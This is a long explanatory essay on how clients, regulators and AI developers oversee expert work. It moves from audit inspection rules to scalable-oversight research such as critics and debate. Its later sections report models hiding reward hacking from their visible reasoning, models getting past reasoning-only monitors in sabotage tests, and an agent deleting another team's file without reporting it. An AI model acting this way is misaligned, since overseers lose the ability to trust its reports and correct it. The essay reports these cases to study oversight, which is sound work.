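If a second expert agrees with Wells, the client can be more confident in the answer, but still won't know whether Wells reasoned his way to it. The second expert may have her own reasons to agree or disagree, especially if she hopes to win the next contract, so the client should exclude her from that work in advance. Two days of her time at $3,000 a day would cost $6,000. A client with less to spend could ask her only about the two or three judgments that would change the recommendation.

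## How audit checks work that its users cannot see

A hospital group can sample its consultants' claims or hire a second expert, but an investor who reads an audit opinion can do neither. Investors rely on other people, most of whom work for the audit firm, to check the work behind the opinion.

### Checks inside the firm

Auditors must record their work so that an experienced auditor with no connection to the job could understand what they tested, what evidence they found and why they reached their conclusions. The file must also show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it and when. In the United States, the firm has 14 days after releasing its opinion to complete the file. It can add to the file later, with a dated explanation, but can't delete anything, and it must keep the file for seven years. Consultants rarely work under such rules, so a consulting firm could alter its records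 after a client complained.

AI makes the audit file harder for an outsider to follow. Under the FRC's *AI in Audit* (2025), British auditors must document in that file the AI tools they use, but the firm's central records can hold some of the information about how it built and runs a tool. An inspector who wants to know why a tool passed over a particular invoice may need both the file and the central records.

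An AI system could also write a convincing record of a test that nobody performed. Audit has some protection against this because auditors collect much of their evidence from outsiders. If the file records that a bank confirmed a balance of $3 million, an inspector can ask to see the bank's reply.

Before a US firm releases an audit opinion on a public company, a second partner or someone of similar standing must evaluate the audit team's main judgments and approve the opinion. This reviewer does not help run the audit and can't have led it in either of the previous two years. The rule gives the reviewer a definite job. The senior associate at Pinsent Masons had no such job when she skimmed a letter because a partner had already read it. But the reviewer usually works for the same firm as the audit team and may see the same AI output.

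The firm's quality system covers what no single audit team controls, such as hiring, training, software and the firm's own reviews of finished audits. A new American standard for these systems, QC 1000, takes effect on December 15, 2026. Its 2024 version required the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The audit regulator later proposed dropping that requirement.

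### Checks from outside

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and inspects smaller ones at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine, mostly by risk and partly at random. The PCAOB then publishes how many of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion.

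Criticisms of a firm's quality system stay private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. In September 2026, the PCAOB (2026) published previously private parts of two inspection reports because the firms had not fixed the problems in time.

The PCAOB can also discipline auditors. It brought 37 cases in 2025, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

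There is no well-known case of a regulator penalizing an auditor over AI-produced work, although a less prominent one may exist. The PCAOB may expect such cases. *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that it created five enforcement units in November 2026, including one for "super intelligence". That appears to be the regulator's term for AI.

### The British guidance on AI tools

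In March 2026, the FRC published guidance on generative and agentic AI that describes three risks. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), no other audit regulator had issued such guidance, and the FRC was not responding to bad audits.

Besides the five kinds of error that language models make, the FRC warns that vague instructions and old information can make a tool's output deficient. If an auditor asks for a summary of a long document without saying what matters, the tool may shorten every part equally and lose the passage that affects the accounts. If she uploads last year's memo as background, the tool may rely on facts about the company that have changed.

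An auditor may also misuse sound output. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool finds and summarizes the leases in a set of contracts. The auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts, and so never looks for other obligations that belong in the accounts.

Finally, the firm's methodology (its instructions to audit teams) may not comply with auditing standards, so the audit can fall short even if the tool works and everybody follows the instructions. For example, a tool can process all 100,000 of a company's invoices but may provide less evidence about each one than a person would get by carefully checking 60 of them. The FRC accepts that there may be no way to compare the two kinds of evidence numerically, so the firm has to use its judgment and avoid overstating the tool's results.

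A firm can reduce the risk of deficient output in four ways:

- Design: split the task into steps, make the tool cite its sources, and give it a calculator for arithmetic.
- Certification: test the tool before release, including on unusual cases and on known weaknesses such as overconfidence.
- Staff education and governance: train auditors to use the tool, and limit the tasks and prompts they can use it with.
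- Human review: have a competent person check the output, or approve steps along the way.

The FRC lets firms rely less on one safeguard if they rely more on another. If a tool performs well in tests and staff know how to use it, a lighter review of its output may be enough. If auditors write their own prompts, the firm's tests are a poorer guide to how the tool will perform, so the output may need more review. The firm may also accept a tool that makes more mistakes if the audit as a whole still becomes more reliable.

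The share of outputs that stay wrong is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer misses. For example, if a tool is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer catches 70% of its errors, 3% of outputs stay wrong. A tool that is wrong 3% of the time would leave the same share wrong with no reviewer.

But the two arrangements differ if the tests were too easy. Suppose both tools make twice as many mistakes on real companies' documents, so that both arrangements leave 6% of outputs wrong. The reviewer of the weaker tool would find errors in 14% of outputs instead of the expected 7% and would probably tell somebody, but nobody would notice the better tool's extra mistakes.

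The people who review AI output are also prone to automation bias. Daniel Clark, who chairs the Technology Faculty Board of the accountants' professional body ICAEW, complains in *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (ICAEW, 2026) that the FRC confined this subject to one paragraph. That is a little unfair, since the FRC mentions it several times, though never at length. His colleague Ian Pay makes another good criticism, that small firms have no teams of technology specialists and depend on outside suppliers. Such a firm will struggle to do its own testing, so it will have less evidence to justify a lighter review.

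### Board minutes and contracts

The FRC works through two examples from a hypothetical firm. In the first, a tool summarizes the minutes of a company's board meetings. It splits the minutes into numbered passages, summarizes each meeting, looks for themes across the year and combines the results, citing a passage for each point. The auditor must still read the minutes, and must study the cited passages more closely if the summary is surprising or affects the assessment of risk.

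The firm considered whether a more complex tool might make it unnecessary for the auditor to read the minutes, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough. Because she still reads them, the firm can approve a tool that makes some mistakes in testing. This saves less time, but the tool can point her to the important passages and may flag something she missed. She would probably check the summary better if she read the minutes first, though the FRC doesn't specify an order.

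In the second example, a tool chooses which sales contracts an auditor will test. Certain terms, such as refunds, bonuses or a very long duration, can mean that the company recorded the revenue wrongly. The tool works as follows:

1. It splits each contract into numbered passages.
2. A language model extracts the passages that may indicate risk.
3. The model labels clear indicators, such as a refund clause, and evaluates those that need interpretation, such as when the customer takes control of the goods.
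4. A calculator turns the indicators into a risk score for each contract.
5. The auditor tests every contract that scores above a set threshold.

Nobody reviews each contract's score. The tool can refer uncertain passages to a person, and the audit team considers whether the overall result fits what it knows about the company. Otherwise, the firm relies on earlier work by specialists, who chose the indicators and their weights, and by a certification team, which tested the tool on contracts from different industries, with different wording and with deliberate ambiguities. The FRC treats the tool's performance in those tests as a good proxy for its performance on real audits.

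### Who exercised judgment over the contracts

In the contract example, a competent person considered some of the questions, could have changed the results and can defend them, but this is not true of every question.

| Question | Who considers it | Expert judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Which terms make a contract risky, and how much does each matter? | The firm's specialists, before the audit | Yes |
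| Does the tool suit this company? | The audit team, using the firm's criteria | Yes, if the team was free to reject the tool |
| Is this contract risky? | The tool, unless it asks a person | Usually no |
| Did the company record the revenue correctly on a contract the tool selected? | The auditor who tests it | Yes |
| Did it do so on a contract the tool passed over? | Nobody, unless another test covers it | No |

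This procedure uses plenty of expert judgment, but most of it comes from specialists who may never have seen the company's contracts. That isn't necessarily worse than what auditors did before. An auditor who tests every contract above $1 million and 40 others at random hasn't considered the rest either. But the partner who signs the opinion can easily defend that rule. She may find it harder to explain why a contract with a large refund clause scored just below the threshold, and if she can't, she is relying on the specialists' judgment rather than her own.

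The arrangement could fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a company recorded the revenue wrongly on 40 of its 1,000 contracts, and the tool selects 100 contracts for testing. If it catches 90% of such contracts, as it did in certification, the auditor will test 36 of the 40. But if it misses half of them, perhaps because this company calls its refunds "service credits", 20 will be among the 900 contracts that nobody tests.

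The FRC's hypothetical firm trains auditors to watch, while testing the selected contracts, for signs that the others may be riskier than expected, but there may be no such signs. Testing 60 of the other 900 contracts at random would be a more direct check, with a 75% chance of including at least one of the 20.

### Few measurements of what the tools do

If a firm reviews less because a tool did well in testing, it needs to know how the tool performs afterward. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest British audit firms approve automated tools and found that none of them formally measured the tools' effect on audit quality. The firms mostly counted how many teams used a tool, typically to decide how many licenses to buy.

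The review also found gaps in how firms approved tools. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on their approval forms, and some older tools had never gone through formal approval. The firms accepted that their processes might not cover the extra risks of AI and were planning changes.

These findings describe the firms in mid-2024, when the generative AI they had deployed was limited to aids such as chatbots and did not produce audit evidence. Other kinds of AI were already scanning whole sets of transactions for unusual ones. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) reports that KPMG used AI to score millions of entries, and that Deloitte used it on board minutes and complex contracts, much as in the FRC's later examples. The firms may measure more now, but the 2026 guidance says only that monitoring may provide valuable information.

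Firms could use their trials to measure a tool's performance directly. The FRC notes that when a firm releases a tool to a few teams before approving it, those teams often do the ordinary audit work in full alongside it, so the firm has two answers to the same question from each audit. It could repeat this on a few audits a year after the general release to see whether the tool had become worse or the documents harder.

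### The American position in 2026

The PCAOB offers auditors less help with AI than the FRC does. In July 2024, its staff reported that the firms they had spoken to used generative AI mainly for administrative work and research. Two months earlier, a working group had urged the PCAOB to issue guidance and test the technology, but the PCAOB didn't release the group's report until September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Task Force Calls on Audit Regulator to Champion AI Adoption* (2025).

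The PCAOB's new leaders then dropped nearly all of their predecessors' projects. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reported in May that only research on technology survived. The regulator's staff also plan guidance on the use of "super intelligence" by auditors and by the companies they audit, according to its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. Until that guidance arrives, American auditors have to apply general rules on evidence and supervision.

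Inspection itself may change more. In May 2026 the PCAOB (2026) set up an Inspections Modernization Council, a group of outside advisers. In slides for the council's summer meetings, PCAOB staff propose that inspectors start with a firm's quality system and use what they learn to decide how many audits to examine. The slides list controls over AI among the "key controls" that inspectors would probably test at every firm. The board has not approved the slides.

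In the staff's illustration, inspectors would examine 10 to 25 audits at a lower-risk large firm and 25 to 60 at a higher-risk one, plus others chosen for particular reasons. They examined 64 at each of the four biggest firms in 2025. PCAOB chair Demetrios Logothetis has said the new approach could mean more inspections of individual audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). But the PCAOB's 2026 budget is 9% lower, and Gunderson Dettmer's *'A New Day at the PCAOB'* puts the cut to inspections at $6 million.

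Britain is moving the same way. According to Linklaters' *The FRC publishes its annual review of audit quality 2025*, the FRC plans to rely less on inspecting individual files and more on assessing whether firms' own quality systems work. This makes sense for AI, because a fault in one widely used tool can affect hundreds of audits, and an inspector who reads three files may not recognize the pattern. But a firm with an excellent procedure for approving tools can still approve a bad one, so someone still has to inspect individual files.

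PCAOB staff also want AI to do a first pass of inspections, with people following up. If the inspectors' model shares weaknesses with the auditors' model, it may approve the same mistakes.

### What audit committees can ask

The audit committee, which hires the auditor, can see much more than investors can. There is little public evidence on what committees ask their auditors about AI. According to the Center for Audit Quality (2026), PCAOB staff gathered the views of more than 250 committee chairs in 2025. The PCAOB is also researching how auditors' communications could help committees do their job.

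Committees have a useful right that few clients of other professions have. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) points out that an audit firm may show its clients' audit committees inspection findings that the public never sees. A committee can ask for the draft inspection report, the firm's replies, and any findings that disappeared before publication. The same approach would work for AI:

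- For which tests did AI replace a person's work this year?
- Which of the tool's decisions did nobody check one by one?
- How often was the tool wrong in the firm's own tests, and did those tests include companies like ours?
- What mistakes did the audit team find in its output this year?
- Has an inspector examined any audit that relied on this tool, and what did the draft report say about it?

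A team that found no mistakes should be able to explain how it looked for them.

### Rare, late and full of faults

Critics of inspection have plenty of evidence that it protects investors only weakly. Inspectors see a small part of a large firm's work. If a firm audited 640 public companies, 64 inspections would cover one in ten of them.

The results also come late. Under the timetable in the PCAOB staff's slides, inspectors examine audits of the 2024 accounts between April and August 2025, and the public report is due by the end of June 2026, but this year's reports for the largest firms came out on August 13. The firm then has until March 2027 to fix any problems inspectors criticized in its quality system. After that, the PCAOB has historically taken between four months and three years to decide whether the firm succeeded, so investors might not read about an unfixed weakness until 2030.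 If an auditor relies too heavily on AI in early 2027, while auditing the 2026 accounts, the problem would probably not appear in an inspection report before the middle of 2028.

And inspectors have found a lot wrong. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion:

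| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that, in a global survey of regulators, the share of listed-company audits with at least one inspection finding has risen since 2022.

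Some people doubt even the good American results. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, and CLS Blue Sky Blog puts the odds of that happening by luck at 1 in 6,000. The writer discloses in an endnote that Claude did the calculation and that the writer checked it, and offers readers the working, which is about as good as a short disclosure gets. A standard test on the published counts gives roughly the same answer.

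The firms may have improved. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and people. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests that the PCAOB's board, or the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees it, may have removed findings after the firms challenged them privately, but concedes that this is speculation. The low rate can't show whether AI has made audits better, because the technology, the audits and the regulator all changed at about the same time.

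### What inspection is good for

These figures arguably sound worse than they are. A finding means that the auditor did too little work, but the accounts may still be right. Inspectors mostly choose risky audits, so the average audit is probably better than the ones they inspect. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit firms' trade group, also says in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the reports are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

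Inspection works mainly by making auditors expect it. If inspectors check a random tenth of a firm's audits each year, a partner who signs five opinions a year for five years has a 93% chance of at least one inspection. She doesn't know which audit will be inspected, and by the time she finds out, she can't delete anything from the file. By contrast, a consultant could write 25 private reports without anyone examining the work behind any of them.

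How much inspection deters poor audits depends on whether inspectors would spot the fault and whether the consequences would matter to the auditor. Total fines of $17.6 million are small for an industry whose largest firms take in billions, though a partner may care more about the effect on her pay and reputation. Inspection also doesn't help an investor decide whether this year's opinion is sound, because nobody has inspected it yet.

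### What consulting and legal clients could copy

The documentation rules are the easiest to copy. A client could require a consulting firm to complete its file within 14 days of delivery, delete nothing from it afterward, keep it for seven years and make it clear enough for another consultant to follow. A careful firm would already do most of this.

Clients can also ask for a second partner. The contract should name someone outside the project team to examine the main judgments and approve the report before delivery. In the hospital report, that partner would review the 10 judgments and their evidence, and someone else would check the 200 factual claims. The client should ask for a short note of what the partner challenged, because a signature alone doesn't show that the partner examined the judgments.

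A client whose consultant relies on an AI tool can follow the FRC's approach and ask how the firm justifies a lighter review. If nobody checks each of the tool's interview summaries, the firm should be able to say how many it tested, what kinds of interviews they covered, and how often they were wrong. Many firms probably can't do this yet. If a firm can't, the client should insist that a person read the interviews.

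Inspection is harder to copy because a single client has too few reports and no power to punish firms. A government has enough reports and enough power. Suppose its departments buy 100 consulting reports a year and a central team inspects the files for 10 of them, chosen at random after delivery. If each inspection cost $20,000 (an invented figure), inspections would add an average of $2,000 to the cost of each report. A firm that wrote 20 of the 100 reports would have about a 90% chance of at least one inspection, and the government could publish the results by firm.

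Private companies could do something similar through a trade association, but they would have to show their reports to outsiders, possibly including competitors. Attorney-client privilege makes this even harder for legal work. A company that uses several law firms can instead have its in-house lawyers inspect a few finished files from each firm every year.

Clients can also copy, at no cost, the way companies oversee their auditors. Companies give this job to directors who don't run the business, because managers might prefer an auditor who asks few questions. Likewise, the executive who commissioned the hospital report may want the merger to go ahead, so somebody else should choose which claims to check.

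## What professional review suggests for overseeing AI systems

Developers of AI systems face a version of the hospital group's problem. They train a model partly by having people compare its answers, then making the kind of answer those people prefer more likely. If the raters don't know the subject well enough to judge the answers, they may prefer a fluent wrong one. When raters keep making this mistake, the model becomes more likely to give fluent wrong answers, so the damage goes beyond the one bad report that a client would get from the same mistake.

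Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard or too numerous for people to check directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to Amodei and colleagues, who asked in 2016 how to train AI with only limited human supervision. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues shifted the emphasis to systems that might outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

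Like a client, the overseer of an AI system has to judge the work of a more expert party in limited time. Researchers have proposed several ways to make better use of that time.

### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that looks for flaws in another model's work:

1. A model writes an answer, such as a summary or a computer program.
2. The critic lists the flaws it finds and points to the place where each one occurs.
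3. A person checks whether each alleged flaw is real.
4. The person rates the answer, and the developer uses the rating in training.

Having a critic point out flaws saves time because confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding it. If a critic points out that the hospital report relies on a study of two departments a mile apart, a manager who knows the local roads can see the problem at once.

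But the person sees only the flaws the critic finds, and in Litvak's test of AI reviewers, the errors that every system missed were all omissions. A critic can also raise false alarms, and a tired person may accept those too.

It is unclear whether critics will keep up as models improve. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models write answers that are harder to criticize, but are also better critics. If models get better at writing answers faster than they get better at criticizing them, people will miss a larger share of the flaws each year without knowing it.

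### Debate before a judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. It works like this:

1. The researchers give two copies of a model opposite answers to a question.
2. Each copy argues for its answer, reads the other's argument and replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
3. A judge who knows less about the subject picks an answer.
4. In training, the developer rewards the debater whose answer the judge picked.

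The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. If one debater uses a false figure, the other should find it and explain the problem in terms the judge can follow.

Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as this judge, as is a client with one consultant. Judges in earlier experiments did worse with consultancy than with debate, often because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. But the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, which is much more often than most clients should expect.

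*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest recent experiments, with 507 human participants. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each participant chose a statement before and after reading the arguments. Because overseers have prejudices, the researchers also arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

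| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41% | 58% | Yes |
| People, after hearing one adviser | 51% | 49% | No |
| Groups of people voting after a debate, weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85% | 79% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, after a debate | 72% | 48% | Yes |

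Debate helped people, but judges in the main debate condition were right only 58% of the time, and guessing would have been right half the time. The percentages imply that this condition had 92 judges, which gives a margin of error of about ten points, so their accuracy could be no better than guessing. An overseer could do better by relying only on confident judges. People who reported at least 85 out of 100 confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, though they made up only 28% of the sample.

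Training models through debate can help, but it also has risks. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debate training reduced reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the job properly. In another, training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests having the two models work together to narrow their disagreement to a simpler point that a weaker judge can check, rather than compete to win. For example, two models that disagreed about the hospital merger might narrow their disagreement to whether the ambulance times include winter journeys, which a manager could settle with one phone call.

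All of these methods may get weaker as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites 2025 research on four games in which a weaker system oversaw a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success fell in every game as the stronger system improved.

### Non-experts with AI help

To test an oversight method, researchers need a task on which somebody knows the right answers. In one design, they pick a task that a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts then do the task with the model's help, using the method being tested. Experts take no part until the end, when researchers use their answers to score the results. If the method works, the non-experts should beat the model alone and come close to the experts.

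Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022 with exam questions and reading-comprehension questions. Their participants only chatted with an unreliable model, yet did substantially better than the model or the participants did alone. In the Los Angeles trial of debt-collection cases, by contrast, law students with AI were only about a point more accurate than the AI alone. The 2022 model was much weaker, so people probably had more errors to correct.

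According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, no leading AI lab has been documented using such oversight methods in production. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a 2026 review, says it is too early to rank debate against its main alternatives for AI agents doing real work.

### Judging research proposals

Most of these experiments use questions with a known answer. The hospital report's ten judgments have no known answer, and neither do many questions in AI safety research, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Labs would like AI to help with that research, so they need to know whether it can tell a good idea from a bad one.

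In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same proposals as experienced researchers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each question, first alone and then in pairs, discussing their disagreements and revising their scores.

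Before the discussions, the researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% on the judgments they held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher only with members of the other pair, so partners persuading each other can't fully explain the rise.

They then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had rated at least two points apart. They estimated that another researcher would agree 77% of the time on these pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Most of the others agreed close to 50% of the time, and the worst agreed 41% of the time, though with so few pairs each score could easily be off by ten points.

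Some of the models' mistakes are ones a junior analyst might make. The models put too much weight on whether a proposal answered the question as written, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals addressed the same question. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

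Being good at other work doesn't seem to help models much on TASTE. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, but three newer ones hadn't when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Two scored near chance and one below it, according to Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*.

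A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither side made much effort, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which the schedule confirms, and the models couldn't search the web. More fundamentally, nobody ran the proposed studies, so the 77% measures how often experts agree, not how often they are right. Models that scored badly may have had good reasons to disagree, but a lab can't tell whether they did, which is why it wanted the test.

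*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, written by six AI models that had read the literature up to 2025, with papers published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. A client who reads a polished report should expect the same pattern.

How an overseer asks for expert opinions also matters. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for experts to assess work that has no verifiable answer. Experts ranked the work much more accurately when they picked the better of two pieces than when they scored each piece against a checklist (a rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15), and picking took less than half the time. The hospital group could therefore show its second expert two versions of the risk assessment instead of asking for marks out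 of ten.

### A penalty on candid reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives overseers something like a consultant's working notes. In October 2026, Google reported in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* what happened when training accidentally penalized a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

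Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model started with 100 hacks and their number grew in line with those features, to 126. An overseer who read the reasoning would have seen 89 hacks at the start and 80 at the end, and might have concluded that the model was improving.

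The run was small and not part of any production model. But talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty, so the penalty probably caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Clients who trust a firm less for admitting it uses AI create a similar pressure, since firms lose work by being open. But a consultant who keeps quiet has usually decided to, whereas Google's figures can be explained without any intention in the model, because training made the penalized wording rarer. Schilke and Reimann measured how much trust people lose by disclosing AI use, but not how many then stop disclosing it, so the evidence on professionals is less direct.

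Clients should penalize a professional for citing an invented source, but not for admitting that AI found it. Similarly, developers should penalize a model for a bad solution without penalizing its reasoning. Even then, a model penalized for hacks in its final score could still learn to reason about them less openly.

### If clients can't verify experts, can anyone verify AI?

A pessimist might argue that people can't verify AI, because clients can't verify the work of experts who use it and overseeing an AI system is at least as hard.

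The claim about clients is only partly true. Deloitte's clients could have found the invented books but apparently didn't look, which is fixable. However, even with plenty of time, they couldn't have told from a finished report whether somebody had weighed its judgments.

AI is at least as hard to oversee as human professionals in some ways and easier in others. A model may produce more work in a day than its overseers could read in a year, and its abilities may change with the next version. But a developer can test a model in ways that a client can't test a law firm partner, such as asking it the same question 500 times, changing one fact to see whether the answer changes, or planting errors and counting how many it detects.

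Overseers are sometimes more expert than the AI they oversee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. People there can still recognize bad work because they could do it better themselves. Overseers have already lost that advantage in parts of mathematics, and it would be rash to plan on keeping it elsewhere.

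Even if both claims were true, the conclusion would confuse two meanings of "verify". A client with a single report wants to know whether that report is right. A developer can also test a model on thousands of questions with known answers to learn how often it gets that kind of question wrong, and may then be able to rely on it without checking every answer. *TASTE* shows that this works much less well for judgments nobody can score, so the pessimist is close to right about those, at least for now.

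### Checks, records and second opinions

Unpredictable checks are also useful for overseeing AI. Random inspection makes a firm careful because being caught would lose it money. A model has no money to lose, but a failed check during training can change the model, so random spot checks discourage whatever they catch. After release, the checks only reveal problems. They should also look like ordinary work, since a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test is like a firm that knows which 51 claims the client will check.

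Work records are easier to get from an AI system than from a consultant, because software can log every file it opens and every command it runs. The system's stated reasoning is a less dependable part of that record. OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-6.2 models, quoted in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026), found them harder to monitor than earlier models in ordinary tests. They also do harder tasks without any visible reasoning. In tests of sabotage, the models sometimes got past monitors that saw only their reasoning, but rarely past those that saw the full record of what they did. Similarly, in an audit, a bank's reply is better evidence than the auditor's account of having asked for it.

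Second opinions help only if they are independent. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, panels of AI judges discussed each debate before giving a final answer. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven judges drawn from five different models from 58% to 64%. The accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 51% to 48%, which may be due to chance. Among the copies, judges in the minority with the right answer gave it up more often than judges with the wrong answer corrected theirs. Requiring a panel of three copies to agree on one answer lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%.

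Human judges of a debate did best when they voted without discussing it first. But *TASTE*'s researchers agreed more after talking, partly because some had misread a proposal the first time. An overseer can get the benefits of both voting and discussion by recording each judge's answer before the discussion and keeping that record afterward.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Courts can fine a lawyer or suspend a license, but they can't do either to a model. Someone else, such as the developer or the professional who signed the work, has to bear the loss from the model's mistakes. That person then has a reason to check the work, but only if they can recognize those mistakes.

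A reputation is useful when the person or firm it describes lasts. A law firm's record over 20 years helps predict the quality of its next brief, but a model's record may stop being useful when the developer replaces the model, possibly within months. A single version does an enormous amount of work, though, so its record builds up quickly.

Errors by human professionals are also more spread out than errors by a single AI model. Suppose 1,000 clients each have their own consultant, and each consultant independently has a 1% chance of misreading a new rule. About ten clients get bad advice, and one of them may find out by comparing notes with another client. If all 1,000 clients instead rely on one model with the same 1% chance of misreading the rule, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 1% chance that everybody does. The average number of clients who get bad advice is the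 same, but if the model is wrong, comparing notes won't reveal the error because every client got the same advice.

Clients can tolerate rare failures because most are limited and money can repair many of them. Failures by AI agents that act on their own are less likely to be limited or repairable. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space deleted a file another team was using and didn't report it.

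A consultant who cut corners on 0.8% of jobs would be a good hire, but an AI agent that did so at the same rate over 100,000 tasks would cut corners 800 times, and some of those shortcuts could involve permanent deletions.

Showing that failures are rare enough takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 100 tasks, an overseer needs to check 299 tasks in a row without finding a failure. For a failure rate below one in 10,000, the overseer needs to check nearly 30,000. At ten minutes each, that takes about 5,000 hours, and longer if the checks miss some failures.

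Those figures apply to a model that fails at random. Professional reviewers mostly assume carelessness and treat fraud as an exception, but some AI researchers prepare for a model that works against its overseers. Their approach, called AI control, uses restrictions and monitors meant to work even against such a model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that people now apply these techniques to agents in operation, but that nobody has yet demonstrated a complete argument that the techniques make a dangerous model safe to deploy.

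### Work that carries its own proof

For some work, a reader doesn't need to trust the author. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The function is a formula closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out.

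*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a proof 17 million lines long, which nobody could read in a day. But Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a small program checks that every step follows logically from earlier ones. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

A false step would fail the check however well the author had written it up, whether that author was a mathematician, a model or a liar. The reader therefore doesn't need to rely on the author's reputation or inspect a sample of the lines.

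Someone still has to confirm that the computer checked the right statement. Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that it correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. An author could define the zeta function slightly wrongly or add the conclusion as an assumption. Even honest authors can make mistakes, because Lean treats any number divided by zero as zero, and a careless statement may be true only because of that convention. A specialist has to read the statement, the definitions behind it and the list of assumptions. These are short compared with the proof, and in this case Lean's public library already contained the key definitions, which many mathematicians had examined.

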